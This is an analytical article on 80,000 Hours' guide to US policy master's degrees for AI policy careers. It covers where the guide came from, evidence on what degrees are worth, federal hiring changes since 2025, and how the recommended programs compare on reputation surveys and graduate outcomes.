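# 80,000 Hours' guide to US policy master's degrees for AI policy careers

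## The guide, its authors and its place in 80,000 Hours' AI policy advice

80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* (2023) is a free online guide for people who want to work on policy in the US federal government and are deciding whether to get a master's degree. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. According to the guide, most people who want a long policy career will benefit from a graduate degree, and a policy master's usually offers the best balance of benefit and cost. The guide recommends working for one to three years first, then looking for a university in Washington, DC, ideally with evening classes and a workload light enough to allow a policy job, and searching hard for funding.

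Part 1 of the guide covers whether and when to get a degree, and part 2 covers where to apply, how to get in and how to pay. The advice is aimed mainly at federal technology and security policy, AI policy and pandemic preparedness. Readers interested in other fields, such as global development, can still use much of the tactical advice but should ask people in their field which programs they would pick. 80,000 Hours adapted the text from two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. A footnote in the first post, *US Policy Master's Degrees*, warns that much of the advice will not carry over to state governments or other countries, whose institutions and career paths may differ a lot from Washington's.

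### The degrees and what they are for

A policy master's degree prepares students for jobs in government and related organisations, such as think tanks, advocacy groups and lobbying firms. 80,000 Hours sorts the degrees into two groups. The Master of Public Policy (MPP) and Master of Public Administration (MPA) lean towards domestic policy and usually require more economics, statistics and management. Degrees in international affairs, international relations or security studies (MIA-type degrees, after the Master of International Affairs) are more likely to include history and military affairs. International relations degrees tend to be broader and more academic than security studies degrees.

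Universities don't use the degree titles MPP, MPA and MIA consistently. Yale, for example, awards a "Master in Public Policy in Global Affairs". Chris Blattman, who teaches at the University of Chicago's policy school, has written, "I honestly don't know the difference between an MPA, MPP and MIA." Applicants therefore learn little from the title and have to look at the required courses, the electives and the jobs that graduates and professors have held. One MPP student with a degree in applied mathematics told the authors that the core economics and statistics classes had been "pretty redundant". For AI policy, the authors suggest a program with few irrelevant requirements and many electives on subjects like AI, cybersecurity, export controls and US-China relations.

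Whether a program is practitioner-oriented or academic matters more. Academic programs teach theory and research methods to future researchers. Practitioner-oriented programs prepare students for policy jobs, with less coursework, more time for paid work and contact with people already in government. At Harvard, the Kennedy School of Government trains practitioners, while the Department of Government concentrates on formal theory and quantitative methods. Someone who chooses an academic program by mistake can end up with a good degree that doesn't usually lead into Washington policy work.

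A full-time policy master's usually takes two academic years. Students spend much of the first year on core classes and do an internship over the summer. In the second year they take electives and often do a "capstone", a group project on a problem from an outside client. Universities also run mid-career programs, mostly for people with at least five to seven years of full-time work experience. These programs often omit the internship and capstone.

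All of this builds what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and experience that put a person in a better position to have an impact later. The guide divides the knowledge part of career capital into three kinds. Students learn the culture and vocabulary of Washington, where people use terms like "interagency" and "NDAA" (the annual defence authorisation act) without explaining them. They learn how government works, for example how Congress appropriates money or how someone gets a security clearance. They also learn a particular field well enough to answer questions such as how US export controls on computer chips will affect AI development in China.

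Career capital also explains some advice that would seem odd if the point of a degree were to learn as much as possible. The authors count a light workload as an advantage because they think students also learn a great deal from a job alongside the degree, and get most of the value of the contacts and the credential however many classes they take. They also prefer general degrees to specialised ones because general degrees make it easier to change fields later, and students can still specialise through internships and electives.

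### Who wrote it, and on what basis

In a note at the foot of the page, 80,000 Hours credits "a separate US policy master's guide" and adds that the adaptation does not imply endorsement by the original authors. This disclaimer is probably a formality, since open licences such as Creative Commons Attribution forbid anyone who reuses a text from suggesting that its author endorses the result. It is not evidence that the original authors disliked the new version.

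US Policy Careers appears to have written the Forum posts. It is a collective account whose comments include no personal names and switch between "I" and "we". The best evidence is its reply to a foreign national who asked whether a security studies degree was worth getting. As an author would, it cited "the other factors outlined in this post" and linked to "our guide" for foreign nationals.

The account also wrote in its reply that citizenship is generally a bigger barrier than a security clearance, because non-citizens typically can't work directly for the US government in any field. It described a security studies degree as in effect an international relations degree with a security angle, which doesn't necessarily shut anyone out of other policy work. It added that Americans often discuss AI in terms of national security, while Europeans more commonly talk about consumer protection and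 privacy. This partly explains why a guide for people interested in AI puts a security studies program at the top of its list.

The authors base their advice on several years of personal experience in Washington policy work, background reading, and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. These sources are reasonable evidence of practical matters such as which classes turn out to be useful, whether students really hold jobs during the degree, and how hiring managers react to a graduate student. They are weaker evidence of what a degree causes. The authors don't explain how they chose the people they talked to, and talking to people who already work in policy leaves out those who got the degree and never found a policy job. They acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, where they warn that senior officials' degrees may not have caused their success, since able and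 well-supported people are more likely both to get degrees and to rise. They also report that their reviewers, all with policy experience in Washington, disagreed about how to weigh a school's prestige against its location.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

Most of the text is nearly identical in both versions. The most consequential change is in the pronouns. The advice in the Forum posts was based on "our personal experience", while the 80,000 Hours version cites "the personal experience of people working on policy in DC". "Our" database of programs became "this" database. But many sentences beginning "we recommend" did not change, so 80,000 Hours now states other people's judgments in its own voice.

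The Forum authors quoted 80,000 Hours as an outside authority on the danger of rushing into graduate school and on the harm that untrained amateurs can do. In the adaptation, these passages became things "we" have written. The guide's agreement with 80,000 Hours' general career advice is not independent confirmation of that advice, because the guide partly draws on it.

Other edits fit the text to a wider audience. *US Policy Master's Degrees* noted that non-policy employers, "including most EA organizations" (effective altruism organizations), care less about credentials. 80,000 Hours cut the quoted phrase, though a footnote still sends readers to the "EA Opportunity Board". Among fellowships for recent graduates, the Forum post listed one run by the funder Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours replaced it with the Horizon Fellowship, but a footnote about scientists moving into policy still names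 the earlier one. 80,000 Hours also removed an offer to support applicants and connect them with people who had been through the programs.

Some cuts made the guide worse. Both versions list cases in which someone should start a degree right after college, and the first is a person who has "worked in another field for several years", which makes no sense without explanation. The Forum post explained that this meant people like a software engineer who has led teams and is too senior for an entry-level policy job but too inexperienced in policy for a better one. 80,000 Hours kept the heading but cut this explanation, along with survey figures on the education of congressional staff.

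The guide also lacks a section it promises. The Forum authors promised a "more in-depth comparison" of master's degrees, law degrees and PhDs in "an upcoming post". 80,000 Hours changed this to "in what follows", but the next section, part 2, is about choosing among master's programs. The only comparison is in the few paragraphs before the promise.

*US Policy Master's Degrees*, the second Forum post, and the 80,000 Hours version all focus on AI and pandemic policy and recommend the same schools. 80,000 Hours' current list of scholarships that require government service includes programs at the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Department, but none at USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government wound down in 2025. But a footnote on application essays still gives a fellowship at USAID as an example of a suitably specific career goal.

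### Its place in the advice on AI policy

80,000 Hours was recommending master's degrees for AI policy well before 2023. It published an article on working in US AI policy in 2019. In *What type of Master's is best for AI policy work?*, posted in February of that year, Griffes (2019) summarised 80,000 Hours' recommendations as four kinds of master's (security studies, international relations, public policy and machine learning) and asked other Forum users which was best.

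The 2023 guide still includes security studies, international relations and public policy, but not machine learning. It generally advises against getting a science or engineering degree for the sake of a long-term policy career, on the grounds that such degrees take a lot of time and don't build the contacts and knowledge that policy work needs. People who already have one, or want one for other reasons, can still do well in policy. Different people wrote the 2023 text, so the change in advice doesn't necessarily show that 80,000 Hours changed its mind. But someone choosing today between a machine learning degree and a policy degree would get different advice from the 2023 guide than from the earlier text.

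80,000 Hours uses the guide to help with one step of a career and covers the choice of career on other pages. The guide ends by referring readers to 80,000 Hours' career review of AI governance, its guide to working in US AI policy and its profile of congressional staff jobs. 80,000 Hours has kept writing about the field. It revised the 2019 article in July 2023 and published an article on the US AI policy landscape in November 2025. The master's guide has barely changed in the meantime. Between April 2025 and September 2026, the length of the 80,000 Hours page changed by about 200 characters. The tuition table is for 2023–24, and the application deadlines are for students starting in fall 2024.

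### The Horizon Institute's version

The same closing list includes emergingtechpolicy.org, a website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit behind the Horizon Fellowship. The site has a four-part guide to policy master's degrees, and the institute's *Policy Career Guides*, a podcast of narrated articles from the site, outlines the last two parts. Part 3 covers application deadlines, prerequisites, essays, recommendation letters, grades and tests. It also has a section on English exams for international students, which the 80,000 Hours guide lacks. Part 4 covers costs and funding.

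Horizon's guide is very probably a later edition of the Forum posts. Its Part 4 lists ways to pay in the same order as 80,000 Hours' text, from university aid and negotiating over it to the last two suggestions, studying abroad and doing a PhD instead. A separate Horizon article on the case for graduate school has the same headings as the first Forum post, in the same order: "Credentialing", "Networking", "Knowledge", "Professional skills" and "Work experience". US Policy Careers also discussed its own posts on law school and congressional internships in its comments, and Horizon has guides to both. However, Horizon credits the articles to the institute, and the resemblance doesn't establish who wrote the originals.

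The Forum posts, the 80,000 Hours page and Horizon's guide are best counted as three editions of the same advice, so finding that all three agree tells a reader little more than reading one. Horizon's is the most recent and the most finely divided by topic, and its six-part guide to law school supplies some of the comparison that 80,000 Hours promised. But it is not current either. Horizon Institute for Public Service revised its article on security clearances in November 2025, but last updated the part on applications on 11 April 2024 and the part on costs on 21 May 2024, so applicants need to get current prices and deadlines from the schools.

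## Whether and when a degree helps: practitioners' accounts and workforce records

The guide's first reason for getting a degree is the credential. In its simplified breakdown, a bachelor's degree is enough for many junior jobs in the executive branch, think tanks and Congress. People in more senior jobs usually have a master's or law degree in the executive branch, and a master's, law degree or PhD at think tanks, but congressional staff can reach senior jobs with a bachelor's. Policy staff often move between these institutions, so 80,000 Hours warns that stopping at a bachelor's can close off later moves. Even employers with no formal requirement may have plenty of applicants with graduate degrees.

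A degree is also a way to meet people, which matters because organisations fill many policy jobs with people they already know, without advertising them. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, a 2021 Forum post summarising talks by about a dozen policy professionals, offers one explanation, which is that powerful people in government have more to deal with than they have time to think about, so they rely on people they trust to tell them whom to hire. A reviewer of the guide who works on biosecurity said that contacts from a Washington graduate school had mainly helped in a more basic way, by identifying which institutions were relevant, well regarded and open to someone at that career stage.

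The guide accepts that people can learn some of what a degree teaches (Washington's culture, how government works, and a particular field) by reading. But it suggests that newcomers can't easily tell what is worth reading, and that informal coalitions and personalities are hard to learn about from documents. Students also practise writing policy memos, which differ a lot from academic papers. Many agencies, think tanks and congressional offices prefer graduate students as interns or accept only them. The guide cites one master's student who said the hiring managers for both of their internships had been enthusiastic about getting a graduate student and wanted referrals to others. The guide's examples of fellowships that favour graduate students are less convincing, because two of the three, the Virtual Student Federal Service and the Boren Awards, also take undergraduates.

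A junior job in Congress or at a think tank provides many of the same things as a policy master's degree, including contacts, vocabulary and practice at writing memos, and it pays a salary. But it can't provide the credential or student status, so the case for the degree depends a good deal on how much employers care about the credential.

### Education and rank

The federal government ranks most of its white-collar jobs on the General Schedule, from GS-1 to GS-15. According to the Department of Labor's *Guidelines to GS Grade Level Equivalencies*, a master's degree can qualify someone for GS-9 and a doctorate for GS-11. Work experience can often substitute for either. *US Policy Master's Degrees*, the first Forum post, reports the education levels of federal staff at each grade. The last column of the table below is calculated from those figures.

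| Grade | Bachelor's only | Master's | Doctorate | Master's as a share of everyone with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 30% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% | 36% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% | 36% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% | 36% |

The share of staff with a master's more than doubles between GS-9 and GS-15, mostly because the share who presumably have no bachelor's degree falls from 56% to about 12%. The share with only a bachelor's rises too, so the increase is weaker evidence for getting a master's than it appears. Among staff with at least a bachelor's, the master's share is the same at GS-11 as at GS-15, and doctorates account for the growth in graduate degrees. A master's still shows some advantage over a bachelor's alone, since for every 100 people with only a bachelor's, there are 58 with a master's at GS-11 and 75 at GS-15. But people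 with only a bachelor's are the largest group at GS-15, the top of the scale.

These figures also cover accountants, engineers and nurses, whose work has little to do with policy. Figures for single agencies are more relevant. *The Story of Maria* (2014), an infographic from the US Office of Personnel Management, ranks agencies by the share of staff with a degree beyond a bachelor's. The White House's Office of Management and Budget came first with 87.6%, and the Department of Education came tenth with 55.9%. These shares include law degrees and doctorates, so they show that graduate degrees are normal at these agencies, but not that a policy master's is the best one to get.

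The most useful federal figures come from OPM's *Making the Grade* (2014), which estimated an employee's chance of becoming a manager or supervisor within their first decade of federal service. The chance was 15% with a high school education or an associate's degree, 18% with a bachelor's and 23% with a higher degree. The five-percentage-point advantage of a graduate degree over a bachelor's is worth having, but it is much smaller than the advice to look up the degrees of senior officials might lead readers to expect.

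A survey of Washington-based congressional staff found that 39% had only a bachelor's degree and 38% had a graduate degree (23% a master's, 13% a law degree and 2% a PhD). The rest didn't report their education, so it's unclear which group is larger. Daniel Drezner's *The Ideas Industry* (2017), as quoted on the Forum, reports that in a sample of think tanks, 53% of scholars have PhDs at those founded before 1960, 23% at those founded from 1960 to 1980 and 13% at newer ones. These figures cover PhDs rather than master's degrees, but they suggest that a young AI policy organisation with an agenda to promote will care less about academic credentials than an old institution that resembles a university without students.

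None of these records compares similar people with and without a degree, so the warning about senior officials' degrees applies to all the records. Age also matters, since older staff have had more time to earn both degrees and promotions. Sometimes the degree comes after the success, because agencies often pay for their employees' graduate studies.

In 2019 a UK civil servant with a public policy master's from King's College London answered questions on the Forum about AI policy degrees. Asked whether the degree had led to a job that would have been out of reach without it, the civil servant said no. They could have joined the Civil Service anyway, but were probably one pay grade higher because of experience gained during the master's and the time it left for job applications. They had also learned research methods that would have been hard to pick up alone, and were happy with the choice.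 In hindsight, though, it would have made more sense to join first, because the Civil Service will pay for an employee's master's if there is a reasonable business case.

This answer comes from one person in another country, but it is more informative than a list of successful people with degrees because it separates getting in from getting in at a higher level, and raises the possibility of an employer paying for a degree later. The 2021 Forum post draws on several speakers, and its writer was impressed by how often they had achieved large policy successes. But the post acknowledges "significant selection and attention effects", because the writer was more likely to hear from, hear about and remember people with unusually successful careers.

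### When to go

80,000 Hours advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before a policy master's, mainly because the degree works as a "career reset". Employers care less afterward about whether earlier jobs were relevant, so trying out different kinds of work carries less career risk before the degree than after it. Experience also helps students connect classes to real problems, makes up for weaker grades, and improves their chances of getting financial aid and better internships.

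Students at the schools the guide recommends tend to have worked before enrolling. Those in Georgetown's security studies program average 26 years old with four years of work experience, and those in the international relations program at Johns Hopkins SAIS, another Washington policy school, average 25 with two years. These averages don't show that waiting is better. The guide also cites advice from other Washington professionals to spend one or two years in Congress or a think tank first. That advice came from the same 2021 series of talks, so it carries the same risk of selection bias.

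The guide lists several exceptions besides the mid-career switcher with no way into policy. One is someone who has already done policy internships, enjoyed them and considered the alternatives, and so has less left to explore. Another is someone who gets an offer from their first-choice program straight away. A third is someone who can finish a combined bachelor's and master's in five years, though the guide warns that this can mean settling for a weaker university and making fewer contacts.

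The last exception is for people who can't get policy experience without a degree. Applicants commonly try for several dozen positions before getting one, so a few rejections mean little. But according to the guide, someone who gets nowhere after a few dozen applications isn't yet competitive and should consider graduate school. This exception is important despite coming last, because the general rule assumes that a new graduate can find relevant work for those one to three years.

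The authors also suggest that people who plan to wait apply to a few top programs early. They may be able to defer an offer, they learn how competitive they are, and their professors still remember them well enough to write references. The risk is that they find an offer hard to turn down and go to graduate school mainly because it was the easiest next step.

The guide gives fairly conventional reasons against getting a degree at all. People unsure about policy should test it first, because employers in many other fields care less about credentials. A degree also takes one or two years and a lot of money. Anyone who wants a US PhD should skip the master's, since the first year or two of the PhD covers similar material.

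### Federal hiring since 2025

The guide's example of what a degree can lead to is the Presidential Management Fellowship, a program dating from 1977 that recruited people with advanced degrees into the federal civil service. In the example, an undergraduate internship helps a student get into a top master's program, and the internship and the degree together help the student win the fellowship. That route no longer exists because President Trump ordered the program's end in February 2025. By March, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025), agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave.

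OPM cancelled the announcement of the 2025 finalists and repealed the program's rules that August. OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) gave the remaining fellows, fewer than 650, until July 2026 at the latest to move into regular federal jobs or leave. OPM argued that agencies could recruit the same people through other programs for interns and graduates. Agencies had been paying $8,000 per fellow and $2 million to $2.5 million a year in total, which implies roughly 250 to 310 new fellows a year. That is a small number in a workforce of about two million, but the program required a graduate degree, so its closure removes one of the clearest benefits of graduate school.

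Ordinary hiring also shrank. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025 while about 127,000 joined, and that the agencies' workforce fell by more than 11%. Probationary employees, typically new staff, left at a higher rate than the workforce as a whole, according to *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026). In January 2026, only 7.9% of federal employees were under 30, compared with 19.4% of the US labour force in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*.

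The government has since started recruiting young people again. In *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), told agencies that at least 33% of their outside hires in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 should be early-career staff, including interns and recent graduates. He also told them to reserve jobs for people with skills in AI, data science and cybersecurity, and to put new jobs outside the Washington area where they can. The underlying executive order exempts national security positions, which include many of the jobs the guide's readers want. It is unclear whether enough young people will apply. *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) describes Kupor and the transportation secretary urging students at a Texas university to consider federal careers despite the cuts.

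OPM is also moving away from degree requirements. In April 2026, Kupor announced in *Merit Matters* that the agency would rewrite all 604 federal job classifications so that degrees and years of experience no longer keep out people with the right skills. He argued that employers use degrees as a shortcut because evaluating people properly is hard work. Technical IT jobs came first, and their applicants now take a formal assessment. Under OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Governmentwide Implementation Plan*, the shift to skills assessments should be complete in fiscal year 2028, before students who start a two-year degree in autumn 2027 graduate.

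Former officials doubt that this will go smoothly. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs* (2026), Gabe Menchaca, a former adviser in the Biden White House's budget office, pointed out that good tests are expensive and that Congress provided no extra money for them. Tests are also easier to write for programmers than for people who draft export control policy. An agency that stops requiring a degree can still prefer applicants who have one.

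Even so, the change weakens the guide's argument in the executive branch, where it was supposed to be strongest. A new graduate with little experience could use a master's to qualify for GS-9. If agencies come to rely on assessments, that formal advantage shrinks, and the contacts, knowledge and internships have to justify the degree's cost. A new president will take office in January 2029, a few months before such a student graduates, and could reverse the executive orders. But the Chance to Compete Act is a statute and passed with large majorities, so the turn towards skills-based hiring may well outlast the current administration.

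### Alternatives to a policy master's

Law school takes three years full-time. The guide recommends it to people who want to be government lawyers or work on legal advocacy, can get into a top school, enjoy law, and want a well-paid career to fall back on. A US PhD usually takes five or six years but often comes with funding. It suits people who want to keep an academic career open or are aiming for jobs where employers expect a doctorate, such as senior posts in science funding. At think tanks, a master's and several years in government often count for about as much as a PhD.

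The guide's advice against getting a science or engineering degree for the sake of a policy career needs some qualification in 2026. The federal government's most visible new route for early-career staff is the US Tech Force, which recruits software engineers, data scientists and AI and cybersecurity specialists. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), most recruits were to enter at GS-13 or GS-14, at least four grades above the level a master's degree qualifies someone for. Someone who builds software for an agency may have little say in its AI policy, but a federal technology job would give people with technical degrees experience of government before they move into policy, which they can do through fellowships such as TechCongress and the AAAS fellowship.

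Policy fellowships are the closest alternative to a master's. Many require an advanced degree, but the guide names five for recent college graduates: the Horizon Fellowship, TechCongress, the STPI Science Policy Fellowship, the Scoville Peace Fellowship and the Endless Frontier Fellowship. They last from about six months to two years and pay people to do policy work. But recent graduates may have to compete with more experienced applicants, and TechCongress's junior fellows typically have several years of work experience.

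80,000 Hours describes internships, fellowships and junior jobs more as complements to a master's than as substitutes for one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a senior post in an agency or an established think tank, but less clearly so for someone who wants to work in Congress or at a young advocacy organisation. A fellowship there provides contacts, references and a recognised credential, and the fellow can decide about a degree later, with better information and perhaps an employer willing to pay for it.

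### Urgency and the dates

Some people in AI policy object that there isn't time for a degree, because the most important decisions may come within a few years. The guide accepts that this counts against graduate school, especially a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject. But its view, which dates from 2023, is that this is rarely a decisive reason to skip a master's for someone who would otherwise want one.

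Most programs have application deadlines between December and February for the following autumn. Someone who applies now would therefore start in autumn 2027.

| Route from 2027 | Usual length | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fellowship | 6 months to 2 years | 2028–2029 |
| Policy master's | 2 years | spring 2029 |
| Law school | 3 years | spring 2030 |
| Work first, then a master's | 3 to 5 years | spring 2030–2032 |
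| US PhD | 5 to 6 years | 2032–2033 |

How much the two years matter depends on what the person would otherwise do with them and how long policy work will remain valuable. Suppose every year of policy work is equally useful until some cutoff and useless afterwards. If the cutoff comes ten years after the degree starts, a full-time student gives up two years of work and keeps eight, so the degree has to make each remaining year 25% more valuable to break even. With a five-year cutoff, it has to make each remaining year 67% more valuable. With a three-year cutoff, the one remaining year has to be worth three times as much.

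A half-time policy job during the degree cuts the required gain in effectiveness to about 13% for the ten-year cutoff and 33% for the five-year one. This is probably the best argument for the authors' view, but it applies only to students who get such a job. However, two years of full-time experience would also make a person more effective, so the degree would have to provide a larger gain.

Short timelines also undermine the main reason for wanting the degree. According to the guide, influence often depends on reaching senior positions, and a graduate degree helps people get there. OPM's promotion figures show an advantage of five percentage points over a decade. Someone who expects the crucial decisions before 2032 can't count on much of that advantage, and has more reason to consider Congress, where a bachelor's is often enough, or a fellowship.

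But many applicants don't have a good policy job to give up. If they would otherwise spend two years on unsuccessful applications or unrelated work, a master's takes little time away from policy work, even on a short timeline, and its internships may be the quickest way in. People are also uncertain about timelines, and someone who gives substantial weight to both five years and thirty has to plan for both. The urgency objection is strong for someone who already has a good offer in AI policy, who should usually take the job and consider studying part-time later, but much weaker for someone who has sent out dozens of applications and heard nothing.

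## Which programs to choose: reputation surveys, alumni counts and admissions data

Someone who decides to get a policy master's can choose from more than 100 programs. 80,000 Hours compares them on curriculum, location, reputation, length, workload and the chance of a research job on campus, but it considers one factor especially underappreciated, which is how easily a student can hold a job while enrolled. Evening classes, a part-time option and a light workload let a student work in a congressional office or think tank during the day and graduate with up to two years of policy experience. One reviewer of the guide called the ability to hold even a partly relevant job "huge for career prospects".

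The preference for Washington largely follows from this, because most federal policy jobs are there and evening classes in another city don't help someone who wants one of those jobs. DC schools also hire many working officials as part-time professors, and many of their students already have policy jobs. A reviewer who went through Yale's program said it offered the same kinds of contacts and career support, but thought that among mid-ranked schools, those in Washington probably give much better access to people who work in policy.

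Students in a shorter degree finish sooner but may have much less time for a job while they study. At Georgetown, the two-year security studies degree takes 9 credits a semester and the two-year MPP takes 12, while a one-year biosecurity degree takes 15. The guide also advises most people against dual degrees, such as Georgetown's four-year combination of law and security studies, because policy jobs generally don't require two graduate degrees.

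### The recommended programs

For many of its readers, the guide ranks Georgetown's MA in Security Studies first and the MA in International Relations at Johns Hopkins SAIS second. It then lists four less selective schools in the Washington area: George Washington, American, George Mason and the University of Maryland. Outside Washington, it recommends Harvard, Princeton, Yale, Stanford, Columbia and Tufts. The second Forum post names particular degrees at most of these schools, including George Washington's MA in International Science and Technology Policy, which, judging by its title, is one of the closest to AI policy. The authors are more confident about the schools than about the degrees, because universities often change or replace programs.

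The Georgetown degree is still much as the guide describes it. The guide estimates that more than 80% of its students work or intern during the degree, often full-time, but gives no source for the figure. Georgetown University says only that "a large portion" of students work full-time and study part-time. Georgetown University's *Master of Arts in Security Studies* says that most classes are in the evening, so the guide overstates slightly when it says that all of them are. The page also says that students can switch between full-time and part-time study each semester. Part-time students who take summer courses can finish in two years.

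The degree consists of twelve courses. According to Georgetown University's *About the Program*, students take two set courses in their first semester and a core course in one of six concentrations. They then choose three more courses in their concentration, three electives, and one course each on a region, economics and technology. A student in the technology and security concentration could therefore take eight of the twelve courses on technology.

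How much of that would be about AI is less certain. The guide mentions classes called "AI and National Security" and "Global Catastrophic Risks". But Georgetown University's *Concentrations* describes technology and security as covering nuclear deterrence, cyberwar, cybersecurity and data science, without mentioning AI. The program offers about 80 courses a semester, so applicants should read the current schedule and ask students which AI classes they have managed to take.

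Georgetown's clearest advantage for AI policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a university think tank that works on AI and national security and often hires Georgetown students as research assistants. Georgetown University's *Career Paths* also lists CSET among the top employers of the program's graduates, along with RAND, OpenAI and the Departments of Defense and State. The list shows that graduates get AI jobs, but not how many do. Some other universities have comparable centres, such as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Berkeley's AI Policy Hub.

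SAIS is an odd second choice for a guide that puts so much weight on job compatibility. According to the guide, many SAIS students work part-time but very few work full-time, as at Harvard. SAIS also requires earlier college courses in microeconomics and macroeconomics. The reasons to choose it are its location and reputation. Study International, in a promotional article, describes a new curriculum combining economics, geopolitics, security and the environment, and an option to spend part of the degree in Bologna or Nanjing. Someone who chose SAIS to be near Washington jobs would lose much of that benefit during a year abroad.

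The less selective DC schools can be better for people with jobs. In *#WeAreElliott*, a profile published by APSIA, an association of international affairs schools, a George Washington student reports working full-time and studying part-time without burning out. Seven of the twelve courses in George Mason University's *International Security MA* are in the core, which leaves less choice than Georgetown's degree, but one of the seven is on national security technology and policy. Columbia SIPA's *International Security and Diplomacy* has recently emphasized data, with 2026–27 courses on conflict data and statistical programming that are only indirectly useful for AI policy.

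### What the reputation surveys measure

For international relations programs, the guide relies on a 2018 survey by TRIP, a research project at the College of William & Mary in Virginia. TRIP asked US scholars of international relations to name the world's five best master's programs for a student who wants a policy career. Of those scholars, 61% named Georgetown, 49% Harvard and 48% Johns Hopkins. The guide says that the opinions of policy professionals would have been preferable, and that academics probably overrate schools like Harvard, Princeton and Columbia.

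TRIP has since asked policy professionals the question too. Between October 2022 and January 2023, according to American University (2024), it surveyed 979 scholars, 294 think tank staff and 291 policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and Trump administrations. *Foreign Policy* magazine published the rankings in July 2024, after the guide came out. The table compares the 2018 results with the newer ones, most of which appear in William & Mary's *2024 TRIP Survey* (2024).

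| School | Scholars, 2018 | Scholars, 2024 | Policymakers, 2024 | Think tank staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | 61% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Johns Hopkins SAIS | 48% | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| Harvard | 49% | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| Princeton | 38% | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| Columbia | 37% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Tufts | 31% | 32% | 39% | 40% |
| George Washington | 29% | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| American | 21% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
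| Stanford | 9% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| Yale | 8% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

The new results support the guide's top two picks. They support its suspicion about academics only for Columbia, since policymakers rate Harvard higher than scholars do and Princeton about the same. More surprisingly, policymakers are about half as likely as scholars to name George Washington or American. 1% of policymakers named George Mason, and Maryland isn't among the schools listed for them. This weakens the guide's claim that less selective DC schools can be preferable to higher-ranked ones elsewhere, at least in terms of the credential. But a school outside someone's top five can still have a good reputation, and the question didn't cover the value of working during the degree.

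The samples are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 138 policymakers answered the question about master's programs. Georgetown's lead over Harvard comes to about 12 people, and George Mason's 1% to two. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but their lead over the other schools is clear. The survey also ranks schools rather than degrees. Security studies is only one of 11 master's degrees at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown ranks #1 in Foreign Policy 2024 rankings* (2024).

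The *US News & World Report* ranking of public affairs schools is less useful. The magazine asks deans, directors and department chairs to judge academic quality, and the guide doesn't recommend many of the top-ranked programs. In the edition the guide used, Harvard tied for third, American was tenth, and Georgetown's public policy school, George Washington and Princeton tied for twelfth. George Washington was still twelfth in 2025, according to the Trachtenberg School's *Trachtenberg in the World* (2026). Georgetown's security degree ranks first only in TRIP, although the guide describes it as first "on surveys discussed above".

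### Where graduates end up

The guide also uses alumni counts to argue for programs in Washington. Among White House staff in 2011, the most common universities were George Washington, Georgetown, Michigan, Maryland and American. Among congressional staff with graduate degrees in 2019, they were George Washington, Georgetown, American, Johns Hopkins and Harvard's Kennedy School. On both lists, four of the five are in or near Washington.

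These lists are weak evidence that a DC degree leads to a policy job. The White House count apparently mixed undergraduate and graduate degrees. Both counts favour large schools. SAIS enrols about 345 students a year in its main degree and Yale about 35, so Yale would have to place students at about ten times the rate to match SAIS's count. Some of the congressional staff probably had their jobs first and chose a nearby university with evening classes. Their cases are good evidence that people can study while working in policy, but weak evidence of a newcomer's chances of being hired.

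Schools' employment reports are more recent but hard to compare. The last column of this table shows the share of graduates with a good outcome, assuming everyone the school couldn't reach was still looking for work.

| School and class | Reported success rate | Graduates covered | Minimum success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown Security Studies, 2022 | 98% | 76% | 74% |
| Columbia SIPA, 2025 | 88% | 82% | 72% |
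| Bush School, 2025 | 85% | 70% | 60% |

The figure in Georgetown University's *Alumni Careers* counts people who aren't looking for a job as successes. It also describes a class that graduated well before the federal cuts of 2025, so its ten-point lead over the figure in Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Graduates* may have more to do with the year than the school. Texas A&M University's Bush School is not among the guide's picks, but its figures (Bush School, 2026) give an idea of results at a school far from Washington. They cover only graduates who wanted a job or further study.

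None of these rates measures how many graduates work in policy, which is what the guide's readers want to know. Columbia's top employers for 2025 include the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, but also Citi and McKinsey. An applicant can learn more by asking a school how many of last year's graduates took policy jobs in Washington, and how many had those jobs before they enrolled.

### Prestige against location

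The guide's reviewers disagreed about prestige and location. One argued that employers use university admissions to scout for talent, and that an Ivy League degree therefore makes a stronger impression than one from George Mason or Maryland. Another had seen people with international relations degrees in purely domestic jobs at the White House, and thought that the school matters but that the type of degree matters less than having an advanced degree at all.

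Chris Blattman, a Chicago professor, thinks an elite name helps most when someone has little work experience, is new to the public sector, or is changing career or country. He thinks it matters much less for people with long experience in the field. The guide notes that he is not entirely consistent, since he writes both that a better first job can speed up a career and that a school's prestige stops mattering much after a few years. Both claims can be true if the name mainly helps someone get the first job.

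The guide adds that people who have already worked in Washington need a DC school less and can give more weight to prestige. Together with Blattman's view, this implies that location and prestige both help newcomers most and experienced policy workers least.

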